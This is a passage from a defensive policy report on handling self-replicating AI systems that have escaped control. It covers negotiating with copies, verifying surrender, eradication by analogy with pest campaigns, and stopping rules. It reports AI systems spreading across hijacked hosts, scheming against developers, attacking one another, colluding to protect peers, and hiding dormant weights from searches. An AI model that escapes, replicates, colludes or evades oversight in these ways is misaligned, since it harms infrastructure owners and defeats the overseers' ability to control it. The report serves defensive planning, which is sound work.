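Modern hostage negotiation began after the 1972 Munich Olympics, where a hostage-taking ended in many deaths. New York's first class of police negotiators, all detectives, graduated in April 1973, according to the NYPD's *Talk to Me*. *Hostage Negotiations* (Bolz, 1982) explains that the city's plan combined containment with negotiation. Louden (2019) reports that most American police departments with at least 100 officers had adopted some version of the plan by 1999.

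In a police standoff, containment comes before negotiation. Police Magazine advises the first officer on the scene to set up inner and outer perimeters, move bystanders away, keep volunteers from talking to the suspect, and promise nothing. A trained negotiator then starts talking while an armed team stays ready. Talking gives that team time to prepare and may reveal who is inside. It can also lead to a partial surrender, as when a hostage-taker lets some people go in return for food.

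Miller credits containment and negotiation with resolving 95% of hostage crises without deaths. Such figures need some caution because police forces report to the FBI's incident database voluntarily and, according to *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, it probably contains many omissions and errors.

Success also depends on the perimeter. Once it holds, delay usually helps the police, because people inside get tired and hungry. AI copies don't tire, and any copies outside the perimeter keep multiplying. Dolnik (2003) points out that the methods that work well in sieges don't carry over to kidnappings, in which the police usually don't know where the hostage is. A company network that staff have cut off from the internet is a bit like a siege, but copies scattered across thousands of unknown hosts are more like a kidnapping.

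Most crises that police negotiators handle involve no hostages, and the person usually asks to be left alone. A replicating system might well ask for the same thing, but defenders can't agree to that while it is still spreading.

### The case for a deal

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to explain why humans and a misaligned AI, one with goals that people don't want, might fight even though both would do better in peace. The model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack.

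| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs and the humans face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AIs expect an attack, attacking earns them 1,000 instead of nothing. If they expect to be left alone, attacking earns them 5,000 instead of 3,000. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans, so each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

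A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that the two sides could make small trades that courts can enforce, such as some computing power for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

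The argument holds only if trade lasts. If there is a 0.1% chance before each exchange that the other side will end the relationship, each side can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000, and attacking looks better again. The two sides must also trust each other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Even if lasting trade were worth 6,000 to each side, the AIs would choose it only if they thought humans were more than 50% likely to do the same. Defenders who are already deleting copies will struggle to convince the AIs of this, so the argument better supports making arrangements before an incident.

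Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a deal with early schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking control. Such an AI can expect more capable models, perhaps with different goals, to replace it soon. The developer would offer to donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research, and disclose security flaws and any signals it uses to collude with other copies. A third party would hold most of the money until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

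Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replies to this line of thought that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most the share of its output that it would lose without their cooperation, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict. If those shares are 30% and 10%, people can get at most 40%. As the AI comes to need people less, the limit falls towards the 10% they could destroy. That share also shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from humans.

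This leaves a narrow opening for negotiating with a replicating system. A company can switch off a system that depends entirely on its servers, so it has little need to bargain. Once a system has spread over thousands of hijacked machines, it doesn't need anybody's consent to keep running. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* raises a similar worry, that AI may improve so fast that deals go straight from being unnecessary to being insufficient. The most promising time to negotiate may be late in a successful campaign, when defenders are removing copies faster than they multiply but can't find the last few. Those copies can expect to lose, and defenders would offer a lot to learn where they are.

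### Whether the system wants anything on offer

The worms in the Toronto and Anthropic experiments spread because researchers had told them to. A copy with that instruction may have no use for money. If a criminal wrote the instruction, the criminal is the one to negotiate with or arrest.

Other systems may have goals that an offer can serve. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they offered up to $4,000 for causes of Claude's choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

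This suggests that effective offers may be small and hard to guess in advance. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) planned to pay models for revealing their misalignment. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models* proposes trying offers on models with known faults, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These tests all involve models that developers still control, so they can't show how a system would respond once it had spread.

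A system that copies itself to survive might surrender in exchange for a promise that its weights will be stored. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) would have a company save the weights of every model it deploys, partly so that it could compensate the models later. A company could likewise promise to keep a surrendering system's weights on an offline disk. One dormant copy would remain, but defenders would know where it was, and storing it would cost so little that they would have little reason to break the promise.

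In some conflicts, no deal would satisfy both sides, even if both were honest. In another version of Salib and Goldstein's game, AIs that obey humans produce 5,000 for the two sides to divide. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. That leaves almost 1,000 to bargain over. If the total were 3,999, no division would give both sides enough.

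### Whether either side can believe the other

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that cooperation can fail because the two sides lack information or can't make credible promises. Negotiations with AI systems have both problems. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model offered a reward for confessing has good reason to suspect another test. The unreleased Anthropic model that mistook the real internet for a replica might also have dismissed a genuine offer as fake.

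Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers never deceive models about deals, reserve a string of text to mark messages that are always true, and compensate models that lose out by helping. Forethought's draft rules, based on these ideas, would require a company to train its models to recognise "honesty tags", strip the tags from anything customers type, log every use, and report on its compliance each quarter.

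The filter stops working once the weights leave the company, because anyone who runs a stolen copy can type the tags and lie. An escaped agent would need some other proof, such as a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check a signature without software tools, and a developer could tamper with those tools. But an agent on a hijacked machine chooses its own tools, so it might be easier to convince than an agent in a laboratory.

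The less a system trusts defenders to keep a promise, the more they have to offer. Suppose a system thinks it has a 20% chance of getting everything it wants by fighting on, and that there is a 25% chance defenders will keep their promise. The promise then has to be worth at least 80% of what the system would get by winning. If it thinks the promise is 75% reliable, 27% is enough. Better defences also reduce how much defenders have to offer. If the system's chance of winning falls to 1%, a promise it considers 25% reliable needs to be worth only 4% of what it would get by winning.

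Promises are harder to believe when the balance of power is changing. A system whose copies are multiplying will seek better terms next week, and defenders about to release a new detector will want to offer worse ones. Mohseni therefore wants people to find ways to bind AIs to future terms while they can still halt development. During an incident, small exchanges that both sides can complete at once, such as a payment for the location of ten hosts, seem more realistic. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also favours deals that finish quickly over long-term commitments.

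It also warns that negotiators may lack the authority to grant what an AI wants. A cloud provider, for example, can't promise that the police will leave a system alone. An escalation policy should therefore name who may make an offer and what they may promise.

### Whether one copy can bind the rest

Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies could count as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. But identical weights don't guarantee identical goals. The Claude agents that attacked one another in Anthropic's August experiment all ran the same model, and one agent refused to join the others in attacking Hugging Face. Forethought isn't sure whether the party to a deal would be the weights, one running instance, or a system of many instances.

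Redwood Research suggests telling other copies about an agreement by putting a summary in their instructions or training the model on documents about it. Developers can do that only with copies they control. The copy that agreed would have to pass the message to the others, which might suspect a trap or assume that defenders had captured the sender.

Even a few refusals can undo an agreement. If 127 of 128 copies shut down, the last one can replace them in seven doublings. That would take 11 days at the Toronto worm's estimated speed, or less than five hours if copies double every 40 minutes. Copies that honour a deal stop spreading, so any later copies descend from those that broke it.

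Penalties can counteract this. In Mohseni's model, variants that keep all their resources take over unless the chance of catching them, multiplied by the share of their resources that the penalty removes, is greater than the share that cooperative variants give up. If cooperative variants give up a fifth of their resources and defenders catch half of the cheats, the penalty has to remove more than two fifths of the resources of each one they catch. A deal that requires copies to give up more needs better detection or harsher penalties to hold.

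Information from a replicating system is much more useful to defenders than a promise to stop spreading. A single copy can hand over a list of hosts or show how it avoided a search, and defenders can use that whatever the other copies do. A promise to stop spreading only helps if nearly every copy keeps it for a long time.

### Checking a surrender

A system might give up most of its copies to protect the rest, because it could soon replace them. If it surrendered 95% of them in return for an end to the search, it would need a little over four doublings to recover its numbers, which would take about a week at the Toronto worm's speed.

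Ransomware victims have often paid for promises to delete stolen data, which they couldn't verify. When police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported finding data that belonged to victims who had paid. Deleting a file from one disk doesn't prove that no copies remain on other disks, and this is also true of model weights.

Defenders can test whether a surrendering system has disclosed all its copies by not revealing which ones they have already found. Suppose they have secretly located 40 copies when the system hands over a list of 180. If only 36 of the 40 are on the list, the system has probably disclosed about 90% of its copies, which suggests a total of 200, with 20 still hidden. Defenders should use copies they have watched without disturbing, since the system could guess that they already know about any they have isolated.

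Even if all 40 copies that defenders find are on the system's list, the list may be incomplete. If the system had left off 5% of its copies, there would still be a 13% chance that all 40 were listed, even if the unlisted copies were as easy to find as the others. They would probably be harder to find, because a system would choose to keep its best-hidden copies. Defenders should use the list to guide their own search, but should never stop searching because of it.

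### What an hour of talking costs

Suppose there are 100 copies, the number doubles in each period of talks, and removing each copy by force costs $1 million, including the damage it does in the meantime. If the system surrenders, it helps with the work, and removal costs a tenth as much. Acting at once costs $100 million. After one period of talks there are 200 copies, which cost $20 million to remove if the system surrenders and $200 million if it doesn't. Talking is worthwhile only if the chance of surrender is above 56%.

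In general, if the talks last k periods and removal after a surrender costs a fraction c of what it would cost by force, the chance of surrender has to exceed

(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/(1 − c)

| Periods of talks | Copies at the end | Chance of surrender needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 56% |
| 2 | 400 | 83% |
| 3 | 800 | 97% |
| 4 | 1,600 | Not worthwhile even if surrender is certain |

A period lasts 1.6 days at the Toronto worm's estimated speed, so defenders could spend about a day on a promising contact. If copies double every 40 minutes, the talks would probably lose their value before anyone agreed on the wording of an offer.

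Containment changes this calculation more than skilful negotiation could. If containment slows growth to 10% per period, a 10% chance of surrender is enough to justify one period of talks. If it stops growth completely, any chance is enough, as long as waiting does no other damage. Defenders can also keep removing copies during the talks, which then take up little more than the negotiators' time.

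Talking also gives the system a chance to persuade people. It may be more patient and better informed than the person it is talking to, and it could contact many people separately, offering one money and threatening another. A reasonable defence is to follow police practice, in which the negotiator and the commander are normally different people. Whoever talks to an AI system should have no power to relax containment, and all messages should go through one text-only channel. Owners of infected machines should know not to make their own deals, just as police keep a suspect's relatives away from the phone.

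### Rewarding surrender without rewarding attacks

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers argue that every ransom encourages another kidnapping, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2018 paper for RAND, Brian Jenkins found little evidence that the American policy of making no concessions deters kidnappers. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in 2016 that terrorists' successes in negotiations had led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013.

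Both findings could be right. Ransoms may encourage kidnappers in general, while one government's refusal achieves little because other governments, companies and families still pay. With ransomware, too, a hospital that pays may get its files back sooner, but the money helps finance the next attack. A rule against paying AI systems would probably also fail if each victim could decide for itself whether to pay.

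The rule matters even if defenders destroy the system they paid. Other agents can read about the payment, and developers may train later models on the news reports. People thinking of releasing a worm will notice too.

A standing offer to systems that come forward is different, because it rewards ending an incident rather than starting one. In practice, though, such an offer can easily end up rewarding both. Transformer warns that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might conclude that it should scheme and save the evidence. A reward for each surrendered copy would be even worse, because a replicating system can keep making copies to surrender.

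The reward should therefore not depend on the number of copies or the damage, and it should shrink with time. It also has to be smaller than the reward the system could have got by coming forward before it escaped. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions a "sanctuary" for schemers that have escaped from laboratories and would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. A sanctuary might attract copies that no search would find, but it would also give models still in the laboratory a reason to escape unless they could get the same allowance by asking.

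If defenders offer a system money or computing power that it can use freely, it could make more copies of itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registering AI agents through legal entities whose assets the authorities could monitor and, if necessary, confiscate. Holding the reward in such an entity would be safer for defenders, but a system that expected confiscation would value the reward less.

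Offering a copy a reward for reporting other copies may be more useful than offering it one for surrendering, because defenders can check each host it names and so rely less on its honesty. Competition authorities use a similar method against cartels. The first company to confess can escape a fine, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. Copies whose tasks have put them in conflict might compete in this way, but copies with exactly the same goals wouldn't, because a reward for one would serve them all.

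Some of the agents at OpenAI saw no way to reach a human. A published address that accepts reports from AI agents would be easy to set up, but it would attract hoaxes, including false reports meant to get a competitor's machines disconnected. A report should therefore lead to a search, not directly to isolation.

### When to talk and when to refuse

Much of the useful work comes before an incident, when developers can publish the standing offer, keep their smaller promises to models, and decide who may negotiate for them. Once copies are spreading, containment should start without waiting for a reply. The negotiator can open a channel to the system once the growth rate has fallen, or earlier if this doesn't delay containment, while other staff continue to search for and remove copies. The system will probably take an offer more seriously if it can see that staff are ready to find and remove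 its copies.

Defenders should refuse any request to pause containment, restore a network connection or supply computing power that the system could use to spread. They should also refuse to extend the talks if the system keeps asking for time without giving them anything they can check. If the system offers to surrender, defenders can test the offer by first asking it to name a few of its hosts.

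The hardest case is a system that controls something people need to stay alive, such as hospital equipment, and threatens to disable it. Defenders may then have to negotiate even while copies multiply elsewhere, because a few hours could be enough to move patients or switch the equipment to manual control. They should use those hours to do so while continuing to contain the copies outside the hospital.

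## Removing every copy and knowing when to stop

Copies that survive containment can start spreading again as soon as defenders lift it. Defenders therefore have to remove every copy, including dormant ones, or settle for keeping the number low. Wildlife managers face the same choice with pests, and they have often tried eradication where it had little chance of succeeding.

### Six criteria for eradication

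Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six criteria for judging when eradication makes sense. They define eradication as the complete and permanent removal of all wild populations from a defined area within a limited time. A campaign without an end date is continuing control. They quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who judged that most attempts had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

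A campaign will fail unless it meets all of the first three criteria. The other three help managers decide whether eradication is better than continuing control. The table applies all six to two kinds of AI system.

| Criterion | System that depends on one company's model | System that carries open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal outpaces growth at every population size | The company can stop all copies at once | Hardest at the end, when copies are rare |
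| 2. Nothing comes in from outside | The company can refuse new accounts | Anyone can download the model and start again |
| 3. Everything that can reproduce is at risk | Every copy needs the model | Some copies are offline, or their owners refuse access |
| 4. Managers can detect the last few | Each request reaches the company | Running copies are hard to find, dormant ones harder |
| 5. The benefits justify the cost | Almost certainly | Depends on the cost of the last copies |
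| 6. The public and the law support it | One company can decide | Thousands of owners in many countries have a say |

The system that depends on one company passes easily if the company can recognise the system's requests and the system has no other model to use. The system with open weights fails the second criterion worldwide. Bomford and O'Brien doubt that anyone can eradicate feral cats where people keep pet cats, because pets escape. A popular open-weight model poses the same problem, but defenders can still aim for eradication in a smaller area, such as a company's network, if staff control what enters it.

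The first criterion is also harder to meet than it sounds. Clearing the goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 3,000 hectares, took 12 years. Goats that survived each year's cull learnt to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat and their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to kill twice the share of goats to keep numbers falling. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting. A slow campaign against AI copies could run into both problems, because surviving copies can share information about the search and have less competition for GPU time.

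How far a pest travels may matter more in eradicating it than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, rodents that breed quickly but don't travel far. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly but travel further. An AI copy can move to another continent as easily as to a nearby computer, so it is more like the mink.

Public opposition can also stop a campaign that is technically sound. A group called Give Our Animals Time sued the US Navy for shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, and the navy had to switch to nonlethal methods that didn't work. Computer owners may object just as strongly to strangers searching their disks.

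### What past campaigns predict

*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) covers 136 campaigns to eradicate invasive invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, 49% of which had ended in an official declaration of success. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the study counted campaigns still under way as failures.

Pluess and colleagues tested four possible reasons for success: a quick start, a small infestation, good preparation, and an island site. Only the size of the infestation had a clear effect. Campaigns that covered a whole country succeeded 32% of the time.

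Authorities with a specific plan for the pest did not do measurably better than those without one. This is a problem for anyone writing an escalation policy, but Pluess and colleagues suggest that carrying out a plan may matter more than having one. They could not measure how well plans were carried out. A quick start made no clear difference either, but 74% of the authorities had begun within a year, so there were few slow campaigns to compare. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (2012), a larger analysis by the same team, covered 173 campaigns and found that speed helped. It also found that campaigns in greenhouses and other man-made places succeeded more often than those in natural ones. A well-managed company network is probably more like a greenhouse than the open internet is.

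How easy a pest is to find may matter even more than how far it has spread. In campaigns to eradicate insects and related animals, each tenfold increase in the infested area reduced the odds of success by about a quarter, while the odds were eight times higher for species that are easy to detect than for hard-to-detect ones. If AI systems are similar, an easily detected system on thousands of hosts could be easier to eradicate than a hard-to-detect one on fifty.

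The record on islands is much better. A database that Pluess and colleagues cite lists 952 attempts to remove vertebrates from islands, of which 784 succeeded and only 88 clearly failed. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) counts at least 1,300 island attempts and covers increasingly ambitious campaigns on larger islands and even continents. It describes the worldwide eradication of rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, as probably the most remarkable success.

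### The last goats in the Galápagos

Each copy takes longer to find as fewer remain. Suppose the time needed to find the next copy is inversely proportional to the number left, so finding one of two takes half as long as finding the last one. In a search for 1,000 copies, the last ten would then take 39% of the total time, and the last one alone would take 13%. A schedule based on how long the first few hundred took would end the search too early.

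Project Isabela, a campaign against goats and other introduced animals in the Galápagos Islands, kept unusually good records of these costs. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago Island. Most cost between $10 and $100 each to remove. The last 1,000 took a year and a half and cost $2 million, and the final few cost more than $10,000 each.

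On the much larger island of Isabela, the team first shot more than 55,000 goats from helicopters. When the remaining goats became hard to find, it released over 700 "Judas" goats, which wore radio collars and led hunters to other goats because goats seek company. Some were sterilised females given hormones to keep them attractive to males. The crews checked the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 wild goats beside them. They shot another 1,085 goats, about a quarter of the total for this phase, that were not with a Judas goat. The northern part of the island was free of goats within two years, and the whole campaign cost an average of $65 per goat.

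### What a captured copy could reveal

A captured AI copy could lead defenders to the others, as a Judas goat leads hunters to its herd, if the copies stay in touch. Defenders would first have to remove its ability to spread, as the Galápagos team did by sterilising goats, and then record its traffic on equipment it couldn't reach. This might work against the Toronto design, in which most copies send requests to a shared GPU host, but it would do little against copies that carry their own weights and never contact each other. Similarly, Bomford and O'Brien note that the Judas method fails with feral pigs because they are less sociable than goats.

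Even a copy that isn't in contact with others leaves useful evidence on its host, which may include stolen passwords, notes from earlier copies, or a list of machines it has set up. But this evidence may not cover later copies made by others, and defenders can't follow the trail through a machine its owner has already wiped. If owners have wiped one host in five, a trace that needs records from four hosts succeeds about 41% of the time.

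Defenders can also run a captured copy many times on an isolated network to see where it hides its files. This relies on copies of one model behaving alike, and there is some evidence that they do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started a programming project together, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Copies might choose hiding places just as predictably. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, because their experiences will differ, so a search based on these tests would probably miss some copies.

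### Deleting software from other people's computers

Many owners won't know that their machines are infected, and some won't act when told. In August 2003 an unknown author tried to solve this problem by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster. Welchia broke into Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted that worm, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The author had programmed Welchia to delete itself in 2004.

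In the meantime, Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, and in September it took down the US State Department's visa screening system for several hours. Its author had no way to slow it once it was spreading, and nobody had asked owners whether their machines could safely restart.

The FBI was more careful with PlugX, malware that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used to spy on computers around the world. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that one version of PlugX contacted for instructions. Over six months, about 2.5 million addresses connected to it. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia and the French authorities worked out how to send it. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did nothing else. It obtained nine warrants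 between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

The PlugX operation avoided the worst problems of Welchia because the command went only to machines that had already contacted the captured address. But it couldn't reach machines that were offline. This version of PlugX also spread on USB sticks, so an infected stick in a drawer could start the infection again.

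An AI agent is unlikely to have a delete command that defenders can use, unless its developer built one in and the agent hasn't removed it. Defenders would also have to delete stored weights and replace any login keys the agent had seen. OpenAI's clean-up in July failed partly because keys remained. Nearly a year passed between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the first American warrant, and even a month would be far too long at the Toronto worm's speed. An escalation policy could save some of this time by requiring draft warrants and agreements with foreign police to be prepared in advance.

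### Sending one AI after another

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and two kinds of defensive AI as responses to a worldwide catastrophe. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. A "hunter-killer" AI would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. Both kinds of defensive AI are speculative and would have to be able to break into computers.

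The two-rate model gives an idea of how many machines digital vermin would have to occupy. If they take up a share v of the vulnerable hosts, the copying rate b falls to at most b(1 − v). The population shrinks at every size only if this is below the removal rate d, so

v > 1 − d/b

With the earlier rates of 0.5 and 0.3 per day, the vermin would have to occupy more than 40% of vulnerable hosts, most of which belong to people uninvolved in the incident. Patching the same hosts would protect them just as well and leave their owners with working computers. Vermin therefore make sense only where defenders can break into machines but can't repair them. Ideally, the vermin would include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

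A hunter-killer is more promising for removal. Vermeer notes that it could use entire data centres, while a rogue AI has to take computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter-killer that people can reliably restrain may be too limited to beat an opponent with no restraints, and Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to build one that is both controllable and effective. Control is less of a problem on networks whose owners agree to the search. They can limit the hunter-killer to their own machines and give it administrator access so that it doesn't need to break in.

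Vermeer proposed both tools for containment. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing copies afterwards, because they can't immediately cut off the networks and data centres that a rogue AI depends on. That seems right for a hunter, which could remove copies from a network while containment stops others from escaping, but wrong for digital vermin, which slow growth without removing any existing copies.

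In Anthropic's August 2026 test, Claude agents with conflicting tasks attacked one another. Over 120 four-hour trials with each model, the agents locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' programs, and disguised their own programs as somebody else's. Current models can therefore find and stop other agents' programs, at least on a single machine, but those agents can use disguises to avoid being found.

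How these fights ended matters more for a hunter. Most trials with older models ended by force or were never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5, one of the more capable models, ended in a truce. That was the right result because both agents were following legitimate orders, but a hunter that made a truce with a rogue AI would be a serious problem, and it might stop reporting what it found. *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (Axios, 2026) describes another study in which AI agents disobeyed orders to protect their peers, though critics say the result may reflect the artificial setting. Defenders could reduce the risk by building the hunter on a different model from the rogue AI's and having people check a sample of the machines it reports as clean.

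### How many clean searches are enough

After the last known copy is gone, defenders have to decide how long to keep looking. Let f be the chance, before they start, that some copies survive. Let p be the chance that one search would find at least one of them. If copies do survive, the chance that n searches in a row all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that copies survive after n clean searches is

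f(1 − p)ⁿ / [f(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − f]

If f is 50% and p is 50%, five clean searches reduce the chance of survivors to about 3%. The table shows how much this depends on search quality, again starting from a 50% chance of survivors.

| Chance that one search finds survivors (p) | Chance of survivors after five clean searches | Clean searches needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
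| 10% | 37% | 28 |
| 1% | 49% | 293 |

The searches also have to be independent, because searching the same half of a network five times is little better than searching it once. Defenders can estimate p by hiding test copies, but real survivors will probably be harder to find because they have already escaped earlier searches.

Another way to look for survivors is to wait. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that pest managers normally do this after dropping poison from the air, because searching everywhere is expensive and any survivors will eventually multiply and become obvious. If an AI system spreads quickly, waiting can reveal surviving copies quickly too. Suppose one copy survives, the number of copies doubles every 1.6 days, and defenders have a 3% chance of finding each copy on any day. There is about a one in four chance that they will find nothing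 in the first week, but almost no chance that they will find nothing in two weeks.

Containment interferes with this test because surviving copies that can't spread are harder to notice. To work around this, defenders can reopen one part of the network and watch it for a few weeks while keeping the rest closed.

To confirm the end of smallpox, the World Health Organization required countries to go at least two years without a case while health workers kept searching, and it offered $1,000 for reporting a confirmed case. Independent experts certified worldwide eradication in December 1979. Two years is about 40 times the usual interval between one smallpox case and the next. The same multiple would be about three months for the Toronto worm and less than two days for a system that doubles every 40 minutes. An adaptive opponent could wait longer, so these should be minimum periods.

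There is no natural level of certainty at which to stop. Regan and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, argue against fixed thresholds such as 5% or 1% and treat the decision as an economic one, using a campaign against bitterweed in Australia as their example. Managers should stop when another survey would cost more than it is expected to save. As a simplified version of this rule, let D be the damage that finding the survivors would prevent. Another search is then worthwhile if

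(chance of survivors) × p × D > cost of the search

Suppose each search costs $1 million, and f and p are both 50%. Defenders should stop after five clean searches if missed survivors would do $50 million in damage, and after eight if they would do $500 million. Ten times the damage justifies only three more searches because each clean search roughly halves the remaining risk.

### Why dormant copies are different

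This reasoning assumes that a search has a reasonable chance of finding surviving copies. For a dormant copy on an encrypted or unplugged disk, that chance, p, is close to zero, so clean searches are almost no evidence that the copy is gone.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing survives, a 30% chance that running copies survive, and a 20% chance that only dormant copies do. Each search has a 50% chance of finding running copies and no chance of finding dormant ones. After five clean searches, the chance that running copies survive falls to about 1%, but the chance that only dormant ones survive rises to 28%, because the searches have made running copies much less likely. More searches of this kind can't reduce the total chance of survivors below about 29%.

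Under the economic rule, defenders should also stop here, since a search that can't find anything isn't worth paying for. But the danger may remain, and defenders would do more good by spending the money on measures that work without finding the copies.

Weeds cause a similar problem because their seeds can lie in the soil for years. EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale* lists how long seeds last and how often managers check a site among the factors that affect whether a weed disappears. Seeds eventually die, so managers know roughly how long to keep checking. There is no such time limit for an AI system's files, because they can last as long as the disk they are on and anyone can copy them to a new one.

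Smallpox does not lie dormant in people, but laboratories kept samples of the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer at the University of Birmingham caught it, almost certainly from a laboratory there, and died. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. Certification therefore meant only that the disease had stopped spreading. For AI systems, too, the most that anyone can certify may be that they have stopped spreading, since copies could still exist.

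Defenders can avoid having to search their own machines for copies by erasing every disk and reinstalling software from backups made before the incident. A company with a thousand computers can realistically do this. Elsewhere, defenders can make it harder for a dormant copy to restart by patching the flaws it used, replacing passwords it may have stored, and blocking its access to models. Gruetzemacher describes a harder case, in which a system hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that reassembles them when the news suggests that containment is ending. Replacing network and computing equipment would remove almost all doubt about whether copies remain, but Gruetzemacher expects governments to do this only after nearly existential damage.

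### Choosing suppression

If eradication fails one of the three essential criteria and nobody can fix the problem, defenders should plan for suppression from the start. Otherwise they may spend the resources needed for an eradication campaign and achieve only suppression.

Where eradication is possible, the choice depends on cost. Let E be the cost of a campaign, s its chance of success, c the yearly cost of suppression, including the damage that remaining copies do, and r the yearly discount rate, which reflects how much less a future cost matters than one today. Suppression for ever costs c/r in today's money, so a campaign is worth trying if

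s × c/r > E

Suppose an eradication campaign costs $300 million and has a 50% chance of success, while suppression costs $40 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected saving on suppression is $400 million, which is more than the campaign costs, so defenders should try eradication. At 10%, the saving is only $200 million, and they shouldn't. The discount rate matters because eradication costs a lot now and most of its benefits come much later, a point Bomford and O'Brien make about pests. For AI, the yearly cost of suppression is also very uncertain, because better defences could make old copies harmless within a few years, or new tools could make the same weights more dangerous.

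Defenders can remove every copy in some places and keep numbers low in others. Northern Isabela became free of goats while about 20 to 30 remained in the south, according to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*. A strip of rough lava more than 10 kilometres long separates the two areas, and crews kept hunting on the southern side. Similarly, hospitals and power companies could keep their own networks free of AI copies while internet providers and cloud companies kept numbers low elsewhere. Defenders would need to watch the boundary constantly because copies could cross it, as goats had once crossed the lava.

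### Conditions for stepping down

When containment ends, Gruetzemacher wants machines to restart in a restricted safe mode while staff check them. Defenders who have chosen suppression can't wait for proof that every copy is gone, but they can still require evidence that the remaining copies won't be able to spread.

A reasonable policy would require clean results from at least two different search methods, each tested with hidden copies. Before reopening the network, staff should also close every known way in and replace every password or key the system could have seen. They could then reopen one part at a time, starting with those where a new outbreak would do the least harm. Each part should stay open for the full waiting period before staff reopen the next. Someone other than the people who want their service back should approve each stage.

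The policy should also say what would reverse the decision. A single new copy might justify closing one part of the network again, while related copies in several parts would justify closing them all. Staff could compare passwords, notes and software versions to tell whether a copy had been missed or newly released. Rangers in the Galápagos similarly used coat colour and fishermen's reports to tell missed goats from reintroduced ones.

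New releases are likely if anyone gains from them. Carrion and colleagues report at least 12 deliberate goat introductions in the Galápagos since 1990, some by people who wanted concessions on fishing rules. When six goats appeared on Santiago in 2009, three years after the island was officially declared free of goats, finding and removing them cost $32,393, including monitoring since 2008, compared with more than $6 million for the original campaign. The response cost so little because rangers had kept monitoring the island after the goats were gone.

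## Shutting down networks, data centres and power

If copies spread faster than defenders can find them, a government may consider switching off infrastructure that the copies share with everyone else. It can close a data centre or cut a country's internet connections without knowing which machines are infected. This is the main advantage of these measures, but it is also why they harm so many people who have nothing to do with the incident.

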